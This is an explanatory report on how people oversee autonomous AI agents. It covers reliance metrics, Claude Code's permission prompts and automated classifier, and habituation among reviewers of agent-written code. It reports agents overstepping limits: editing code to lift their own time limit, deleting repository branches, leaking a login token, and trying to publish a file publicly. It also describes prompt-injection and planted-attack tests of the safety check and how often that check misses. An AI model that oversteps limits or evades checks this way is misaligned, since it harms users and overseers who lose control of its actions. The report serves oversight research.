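# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents, overreliance on them, and ways to contest what they do

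## What it means to oversee an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that turns a goal into steps and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Most agents combine a large language model, which interprets the goal and generates a plan, with a layer of software that lets the model use files, websites and other programs. The person who gives an agent its goal and its permissions is its user. Agents also affect third parties, meaning people who neither deployed nor instructed them, such as the recipient of an email an agent sends or a colleague whose calendar it rearranges.

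Oversight means supervising an agent so that people can recognise its failures and correct them. Most of that work currently falls to the user. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI launched in July 2025. OpenAI told users they would always be in control, because the system asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it at any point. Governments and companies often recommend the same arrangement, calling it "human in the loop". Researchers dispute whether a person in that position can recognise and correct an agent's failures.

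### Delegating the choice of means

A chatbot that only answers questions leaves the user to act. Asked about flights to Lisbon, it returns a list, and the user compares the options, opens the airline's website and pays. A mistake in the list does no damage until the user acts on it, and the user has another chance to notice it while doing so. An agent takes these steps itself, so the user loses that chance. The user hands over both the work and what Passi and Singh call discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow.

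A user asks an agent to "book my trip to the Lisbon conference for under €900." She wants to arrive rested the evening before and would like to be able to cancel, but she mentions neither. The agent plans to rank flights by price, reserve a hotel near the venue and pay with her stored card. During execution, the refundable room sells out, so the agent books a non-refundable one at the same rate. She receives a confirmation for €870, with a flight that lands at two in the morning. The agent has met her budget, the only criterion in her request, but neither of the preferences she left out.

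Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks of an agent and what the agent does. When turning the goal into a plan, the model can misinterpret the user's intent or make a wrong assumption about something the user didn't specify. When carrying out the plan, the agent can lose context, mishandle an unusual case or misuse a tool. They give the real example of The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When experiments exceeded the time limit its developers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. It should have tried to make the experiments faster. Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail less often but still fail sometimes, because any system that can decide how to pursue a goal can decide badly.

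### Steering, monitoring and auditing

People can supervise an agent before, during and after its run. Before the run, the user steers the agent by setting limits, such as a spending cap or a rule against non-refundable bookings, and giving guidance, such as a preferred arrival time. During the run, the user monitors the agent by following its progress, approving or rejecting intermediate steps, and stopping it if necessary. Many agents support this with permission prompts, which let the user approve or reject a single action before the agent takes it. After the run, someone audits the agent by checking the result and reconstructing how the agent reached it, usually from the trace, the record of the agent's steps, reasons and results.

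A user who steers an agent has to foresee what might go wrong. If she gives too little guidance, the agent fills the gaps with its own assumptions, and if she gives too much, she does most of the work she wanted to delegate. Auditing requires less foresight, but it may begin after, for example, a hotel has already charged her. It can also be laborious. Passi and Singh cite a 2025 study by Will Epperson and colleagues of Magentic-One, in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. A user who monitors has to follow the same volume of material while the agent is still acting.

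What a person needs in order to do any of this well is the subject of the four conditions that Passi and Singh set out, drawing partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory:

- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret the intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as the final output.
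- **Control:** the user can direct the agent's work, for instance by restricting its tools and data or by forbidding certain actions.
- **Timely intervention:** the user can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent before an error compounds.

Intervention depends on the other three conditions, knowledge, observation and control, so a pause button alone achieves little. Suppose the booking agent has one. A user who doesn't know that the agent may substitute another room when the first sells out won't look for the substitution. If she can't observe the work properly, she will miss it among dozens of harmless lines in a scrolling log. If she lacks control, pausing only postpones the problem, because when the agent resumes it still has her card and permission to buy non-refundable rooms. Even a user who has all three must press the button in the short time between the substitution and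 the payment.

In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly offered intervention, sometimes control, and much less of the other two. Passi and Singh attribute this partly to effort, since adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done, and partly to a market that rewards agents for finishing work without interruptions.

### Five roles for the user

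How much supervision an agent needs from its user depends on how its developers build it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple one can run unattended on a narrow task. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, each named for the role left to the user.

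| Role of the user | What the agent does | What the person still does | Controls the design must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Plans the work and makes the choices that depend on preference | Invocation or approval before any action |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, does a share of the tasks, takes over when needed | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress |
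| Consultant | Plans and does most of the work | Supplies expertise and preferences, requests changes | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Provides passwords, approves or rejects | Approval requests, with conditions that the user can set |
| Observer | Plans and does everything | Reads activity logs, shuts the agent down in an emergency | An emergency off switch |

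For the Lisbon trip, an operator would choose the flight herself from options the agent found. The agent would check with a consultant before choosing a flight, and she could say that she hates landing at night. An approver would get a finished itinerary to confirm, and an observer would learn of the booking from the charge on her card.

The approver's role is demanding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, anticipate side effects, and keep in mind the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done. Interfaces give little help with this, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people who face a stream of prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of the approver level. Another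 is that the agent has to identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and it won't ask the user about any it wrongly classes as minor.

The observer can intervene only by stopping the agent completely. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this level of autonomy may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think it can be justified when the agent works in a closed environment, or when someone can show that human involvement makes the result worse.

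### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

A person who oversees an AI agent can make two kinds of mistake: overreliance, which is accepting an output or action that is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting one that is right. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, appropriate reliance requires avoiding both, so refusing everything is no better oversight than approving everything.

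Suppose an AI travel agent proposes 100 bookings over a year, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The user responds to them as follows.

| | Booking is right | Booking is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts** | 76 (appropriate reliance) | 12 (overreliance) |
| **User rejects** | 4 (underreliance) | 8 (appropriate rejection) |

Each type of error has its own rate:

- Overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%
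- Underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs = 4 ÷ 80 = 5%

The user made the correct decision in 84 cases out of 100. If she had approved every booking without reading it, she would have been correct in 80. Overall accuracy therefore differs little between a user who catches two errors in five and one who catches none. The difference shrinks further as agents improve. If 98 of the 100 bookings were right, blind approval would give 98% accuracy and an overreliance rate of 100%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, a measure that cannot by itself show whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

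Published rates are not always directly comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. In many experiments the participant first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and may change her mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as overreliance only if the participant was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. If the traveller would have chosen the same bad booking herself in 7 of the 12 cases above, only 5 would count. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment with teams who answered questions with AI help, reports overreliance of 1.7% and underreliance of 3.9%. The 1.7% is a share of the occasions when the team was initially right, and the 3.9% is a share of the occasions when the AI could have helped, so neither is comparable with the 60% and 5% in the example.

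This research is also difficult to apply to agents. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants decide before they saw the advice, and 20 recruited novices. In the research they describe, the AI advises and the person makes the final decision. An agent's user seldom works through the task first, and is never asked to decide on many of the agent's actions. Counting actions the user never examined as accepted seems reasonable, but somebody still has to establish afterwards which actions were wrong, and this is often the hard part outside the laboratory.

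Whether overreliance or underreliance is the more serious error depends on the consequences of each. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats overreliance as more serious for community health workers, because a worker who rejects a right answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who follows a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The booking case is similar, since rejecting a good flight wastes a few minutes and accepting a bad one may cost the user the fare. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), however, argues that underreliance can do as much harm and has received too little study.

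In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues against prescribing human oversight as a general rule. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow AI advice least when it would help them most. He concludes that decision makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. His argument concerns systems that give advice, and it applies only where the system is more accurate than the person. Still, it shows that adding a human check can make decisions worse, which advocates of oversight do not always consider.

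### Older ideas about automation

Overreliance is a result that can have different causes. One is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. A user shows automation bias if she approves a night flight because the agent proposed it, without checking the timetable one click away. If she opens the timetable but misreads it, she has also overrelied on the agent, but for a different reason, and a clearer timetable would help her more than a warning about trusting machines.

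Research on automation bias predates AI agents, as does the worry that automation makes the people who supervise it less able to do so. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with the human operator that it was meant to eliminate. Designers automate the routine work, so the operator gets less practice and follows the process less closely, but still has to take over when conditions are abnormal. Bainbridge observed that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, explain that she used "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem larger.

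Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence for lost skills comes from self-reports and studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a language model, so the claim about agents is still partly a prediction. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a multi-step plan is already under way.

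In a 2019 article on human-robot interaction, the cultural anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over what it did. The term compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision. Passi and Singh see the same danger for users of agents. In the Lisbon example, the record will show that the traveller clicked "confirm", regardless of what she saw on the screen at the time.

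### Contestability

Contestability is the ability of a user or an affected third party to challenge an action, have someone review it and obtain a remedy. People often confuse it with explanation, which only gives a reason for what happened. Suppose the booking agent had cancelled a colleague's hotel room to free money in a shared travel budget. It might accurately explain that the budget was nearly spent and that hers was the last reservation it could cancel without a fee, but she would still have no room. To contest the cancellation, she needs a place to object, a reviewer with the authority to overrule the agent, and a remedy such as a new reservation or compensation.

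Explanations can make an agent's decisions easier to challenge by showing the grounds for them, but they can also mislead. Passi and Singh warn that a model's written explanation of its own steps is often incomplete or wrong in ways that readers find hard to detect. Mitchell and colleagues add that an explanation can increase trust when trust is not warranted. A reviewer therefore needs records of what the agent did as well as the agent's account of why.

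People other than the user may also need to contest what an agent does. Pause buttons, permission prompts and undo commands are available only to the person who runs the agent. The colleague had none of them, and she may have learned of the cancellation only at the hotel desk. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, require it to repeat a task or contest an output before anyone relies on it. Such rules apply only within the organisation that adopts them, so they give outsiders, such as the hotel that loses the booking, no right to contest what the agent does.

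## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked its users to approve its actions by default. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads and edits the project's files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can copy, delete or send almost anything on a computer. Under that default, the agent stopped for approval before every file edit and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has since published figures on how developers answer these requests, and it cited them when it handed most of the decisions to a second AI model.

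### How a prompt works

Suppose a developer asks the agent to find out why a test keeps failing. The agent opens the relevant files without a prompt, because reading them changes nothing. Before the agent runs the test, the software shows her the command and waits for her answer. She can approve it, reject it, or approve it and tell the software not to ask again about commands of that kind. Further edits and commands bring more requests, so a long task can produce dozens.

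She can also decide how often prompts appear by choosing a permission mode. The main ones in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, are these:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What Anthropic suggests it for |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project folder | Sensitive work and unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file operations | Code the user is reviewing as it changes |
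| Auto | Everything, subject to an automated safety check | Long tasks |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no check | Isolated machines only |

The prompts exist because an agent sometimes does more than its user meant. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists cases from inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to run migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a live database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the model took a step nobody had asked for while trying to finish the job.

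An approver has to recognise such a step from what the prompt shows, which is often very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent designs, found that most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports, attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a command that runs a project's setup script looks routine, but a developer who approves it also approves everything in the script, which the prompt may not show.

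### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). In March the company had put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many users click without reading, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

The approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands users approved. It would be the same if the 3% of commands they rejected were exactly the harmful ones.

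Anthropic supports its reading by pointing out that Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of plans, so they are evidently willing to refuse an agent. But a plan comes once, in prose, and deals with matters on which developers have opinions, so they probably find something to object to much more often than in a command that lists the contents of a folder. The gap between 39% and 3% reflects both how closely people read and how often there is anything to reject, and the two percentages don't show how much each contributes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that some agents ask for approval of the plan instead of each step.

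Users' settings are better evidence that people want fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approved any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where users have few if any prompts to read.

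Users may click "don't ask again" without thinking it through. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of a different permission system, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a larger independent study, found more mixed results. It drew on interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents, followed by a survey of 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

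About three quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Salerno and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and social media, and they note that people probably understate their own carelessness when reporting it. Their survey records how developers believe they behave, so it can't establish how many dangerous commands they would catch.

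### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, had already examined how users' behaviour changes with practice. It analysed millions of interactions, using Anthropic's own model to classify them so that staff did not read them. Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, the researchers could link sessions from the same account and compare newcomers with experienced users.

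Users in the study with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the moment the agent stops.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, fewer approvals don't mean less oversight. The company concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion,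 since it sells agents that are more useful when they run uninterrupted.

Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the results suggest that people were only partly acting as watchful supervisors. In 32% of cases, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In another 17%, they stopped it because it was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the study includes no count of dangerous actions that users stopped.

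Anthropic mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and newcomers may approve each action only because the default settings require it. Some of the apparent effect of experience may also be a difference between users. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start.

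The study also examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex as involving a person. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. People who approve every action will therefore rarely see an irreversible one, and human involvement is more common on simple tasks, where the agent has less room to go wrong.

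### One dangerous command among many

In an experiment reported in August, Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the words on the screen, so no dangerous command ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check behind auto mode.

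The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining cells of the table.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

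The testers' overreliance rate was 910 ÷ 1,053, or 86%. The table also shows that they would have added little to the automated check. Stopping every command that either the tester or the check rejected would have caught 943 commands, six more than the check alone, and missed the other 110.

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Habituation, a decline in attention to a signal that has rarely mattered, would produce this pattern, though tiredness or boredom could also have contributed. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a comparable drift over a longer period among people who review agents' finished code. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If slower or more careful testers tended to meet it earlier, the decline would look steeper than it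 was.

The low detection rate is harder to generalize to ordinary work. The testers were paid to work in a disposable environment and had no stake in the code, so they had less reason to read the prompts than a developer whose own files are at risk. Some may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do harm. But developers could also do worse than the testers, since someone who has answered thousands of prompts over several months may be more habituated than someone an hour into a study. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the result doesn't show how well either people or the check would handle ambiguous ones.

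The experiment didn't measure how often the check blocks harmless commands. In March, Anthropic ran the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

### When reading every prompt isn't worth the time

Some arithmetic suggests that the experiment is not evidence that people are lazy. The numbers in this illustration are assumptions, since nobody has published the true rates.

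Suppose one prompt in 2,000 contains a dangerous command and a careful reading takes 15 seconds. The reading time for each dangerous command is then

15 seconds × 2,000 = 30,000 seconds = 500 minutes.

A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 25 minutes a day reading them and encounter one dangerous command in 20 working days. On the other 19 days, she would see no benefit from reading them carefully.

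Now compare her with a colleague who skims each prompt in 2 seconds. Say the careful reader catches 90% of dangerous commands and the skimmer 10%. Over 2,000 prompts the careful reader spends an extra 13 seconds each time, or 433 minutes in all, and on average prevents 0.8 more dangerous commands. Each one she prevents therefore costs her about 540 minutes:

433 minutes ÷ 0.8 ≈ 540 minutes ≈ 9 hours.

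Whether nine hours of careful reading is worthwhile depends on the damage a typical dangerous command would do. Skimming is sensible if the command would destroy an afternoon's work that the developer can restore from a backup, but not if it would wipe a customer database. She saves her own time by skimming, while the loss may fall on her employer or on customers who have never heard of the agent. Skimming can therefore be reasonable for her even when the harm to others outweighs the time she saves.

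She could save time by reading only the prompts that look risky, as many practitioners in the survey say they do. If a quick look could rule out all but one prompt in twenty without missing a dangerous command, she would read 100 prompts carefully for each dangerous one, which takes 25 minutes instead of 500. But this works only if the quick look is reliable, and most of the testers approved a command whose danger was plain from its text.

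The illustration also shows why approval doesn't get easier as agents improve. If only one command in 20,000 is dangerous, the developer would have to read for 5,000 minutes, on average, to find each one. She has even less reason to read, and is less prepared when a dangerous command appears. Asking users to try harder doesn't change these numbers. A designer can change them by sending people fewer prompts, a larger share of them dangerous, or by having the commands read by software, which doesn't get tired.

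### Auto mode

Anthropic chose automated reading in the form of auto mode, which it introduced as a trial for some customers on 24 March 2026 and opened to all Claude Code users on 10 July. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that auto mode had become the default that day for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. Users can still switch back to manual approval. Auto mode stayed opt-in for longer for Enterprise customers, but Anthropic's documentation lists it as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in current versions on every subscription.

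In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, takes over most of the approver's work by deciding which actions to permit and which to block. Some routine actions, such as reading files, skip the classifier. It checks the rest for commands that are irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the environment the user has marked as trusted. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive justification can't influence the decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass examines them.

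When the classifier blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Auto mode also suspends the very broad rules that many users wrote for convenience, because those rules would let commands run unchecked.

In an example from Anthropic's own use, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next. A developer clicking through prompts might have approved it as just another upload command after a failed one.

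On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would start to become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, which extends it to people who don't write software. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, since July Claude has been able to send email, change calendar events and create files through Microsoft 365 if an organisation's administrators allow it, and in September Anthropic began making agent tasks available from any conversation. Restoring a backup can't undo a sent email. Anthropic states that the safety data in its August post cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check works on a message to a client.

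### Tests of the automated check

Anthropic wrote that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. Besides the experiment with testers, it compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from real use in May and June 2026. Its safety monitoring had flagged these sessions, and the account owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

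The comparison is more realistic than the experiment, because these developers were working on their own projects. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the monitoring may flag the two modes at different rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode produces 24 seriously harmful sessions in every 100,000, all of which are flagged. If the monitoring flags 381 of the manual sessions, the harmful ones make up 6.3% of them. If it flags 1,000 of the auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked command makes a session more likely to be flagged, the harmful ones make up 2.4%. These are the published percentages, yet the two modes would be equally safe. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the two percentages can't rule it out.

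Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where mistakes do more damage, so some of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the mode. Because a model did the grading, any problems that both it and the classifier miss would make auto mode look safer than it is.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of the attacks in the first test. Anthropic then strengthened it, and it missed 7% in a second test, which included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode.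 This was due more to the models than to the check, because an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even with permission checks bypassed.

*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, notes that researchers outside Anthropic can measure the check only from within Claude Code, because it isn't available as a separate system and its source isn't public. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an early version missed 81% of risky actions in an outside stress test, which used deliberately ambiguous tasks.

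Anthropic's own figures from March fall between that result and the 89% detection rate. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the check. These cases are more like everyday problems than a planted command is, because a real agent produced them while trying to help.

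The March post is also more guarded than the August one about whom auto mode suits. It calls the check a substantial improvement for someone who used to bypass all permissions, but calls the change "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. In August the company compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. Both statements can be true, and together they make auto mode a reasonable default for most developers but a questionable one for the most careful.

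### Decisions that remain with the user

In auto mode, a user makes more decisions before the run and fewer during it. She chooses the mode, marks which repositories and services the classifier should trust, and can write rules that forbid certain actions in every mode. Her wording also matters more, because the classifier treats her messages as the evidence of what she has authorised. Anthropic designed it to read them narrowly, so a request to "clean up old branches" shouldn't count as permission to delete branches from a shared repository. With manual prompts, she could start with a vague instruction and correct the agent when it next asked for permission. In auto mode, a vague instruction may lead to a block, or to an action she would have refused if asked.

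Claude Code still prompts the user when the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent, and a few actions, such as deleting critical system folders, bring up a prompt in almost any mode. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives some idea of how people handle such requests. In its experiment, 113 participants supervised an agent through one simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Some participants were asked about every action, some saw only the requests that a model passed on to them, and some wrote standing rules in advance.

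In the second arrangement, the model referred 10 actions to participants, including all 7 that overstepped. More than two thirds of the prompts therefore concerned an action the task didn't require, a far higher share than any developer meets in ordinary work. Standing rules did worst at blocking the oversteps, and Salerno and colleagues report that people had explicitly approved most of the overstepping actions when the agent asked. Many participants had set their rules to "ask", which left the decision until the prompt appeared, when they were least prepared to make it. Filtering out harmless prompts saves people time, but they still have to recognise what is wrong with the actions they are asked about.

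Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. This advice makes sense because such changes are fewer and a mistake in one does far more harm than losing nine hours. But users can follow it only if they know a high-stakes change is coming, and the agent no longer stops to tell them about most of what it does.

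## Human review of code and analyses that agents have finished

Agents often deliver their work only when it is complete. In software projects, it usually arrives as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that maintainers can merge into the shared code or reject. A reviewer reads the changes and approves them, asks for corrections or leaves comments. Unlike someone answering a permission prompt, the reviewer sees the whole result and has no agent waiting for a reply, but has much more to read.

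GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, makes these reviews public, so researchers can follow how the same people treat agents' work over several months. *Habituation at the Gate*, which appeared in June 2026, does this for five programming agents, including GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex. It uses AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, and covers about seven months of 2025. Of the 2,494 reviewers in the collection, the study follows the 400 who had reviewed agents' work at least ten times and who wrote 11,429 reviews in total.

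### Two figures for one rise in approval

The study measures the rise in approval in two ways, using the same reviews. When the researchers ordered each person's reviews by date and split them at the midpoint, approval rose from 30.1% in the early part to 36.8% in the late part. When they divided each person's reviews into ten equal steps of experience (deciles), approval rose from 27.9% across everyone's first step to 42.4% across everyone's last.

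The early and late halves differ less than the first and last deciles because the halves include the reviews from the middle of the period, which pull the two averages together. The first five deciles average about 29% and the last five about 37%, close to the result for the halves. Over the period, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

Approval rates are low throughout because most reviews contain only comments. Requests for changes halved, from 11.2% of reviews in the first decile to 5.6% in the last. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between a pull request opening and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the early period to 13.5 hours in the late one. That interval includes the time a request spends waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent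 reading.

General leniency among reviewers doesn't explain the rise in approval of agents' code, because approval of human code fell over the same period. The researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects for comparison. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, and reviewers approved agents' work about 10 percentage points more often than people's.

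The comparison uses monthly totals, so it doesn't show how each reviewer treated the two kinds of code. Reviewers also don't favour agents everywhere. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which studied changes meant to make programs faster, found that people other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of human ones in the same projects.

### Habituation or warranted trust

Reviewers may approve more of agents' code because they are paying less attention, or because they have correctly noticed that the code has improved. Companies updated their agents during 2025, and a reviewer who kept rejecting better code at the old rate would have been underrelying on the agents.

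As with permission prompts, the approval rate alone can't separate these explanations. It combines four quantities:

approval rate = share of sound requests × approval of sound requests + share of flawed requests × approval of flawed requests

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45% of pull requests are sound, and that reviewers approve 50% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones. The approval rate is then

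0.45 × 50% + 0.55 × 10% = 28%.

Either of two changes would raise it to about 42%:

- **Better code:** the share of sound requests rises to 80%, which gives 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%.
- **Less careful review:** reviewers start to approve 35% of flawed requests, which gives 0.45 × 50% + 0.55 × 35% ≈ 42%.

Either the code has improved and reviewers are exactly as careful as before, or reviewers have become less careful and more than three times as many flawed changes get through. A researcher would need to know which changes were flawed to tell which had happened.

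Several findings in *Habituation at the Gate* help explain why reviewers approved more, though none settles the question. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so the rise in approvals was not due to reviewers having less to check. People who reviewed more than one agent's work became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, about 9 or 10 points each. An improvement in only one product wouldn't explain this, but simultaneous improvements in all three could.

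The researchers also modelled each reviewer's decisions and found that approval rose with the number of agents' pull requests the reviewer had already reviewed, and hardly at all with the calendar date. If approval had risen because the agents improved, the date should have mattered more. But each reviewer gained experience as time passed, and with a median of 17 reviews per person, the model can separate the effects of experience and date only roughly.

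The researchers' main argument for habituation is that the reviewers whose approval rose most also cut their comments most. They reason that someone whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has little to write, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

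Experience could raise approval in other ways. A reviewer who assigns an agent its tasks may learn which ones it handles well and stop giving it the rest. She may also have started using an agent to read the code. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, describes an engineer who has an agent read the code, checks its findings and then decides. The platform records only the approval. A reviewer who works this way might leave fewer comments of her own even if her checks were as thorough as before.

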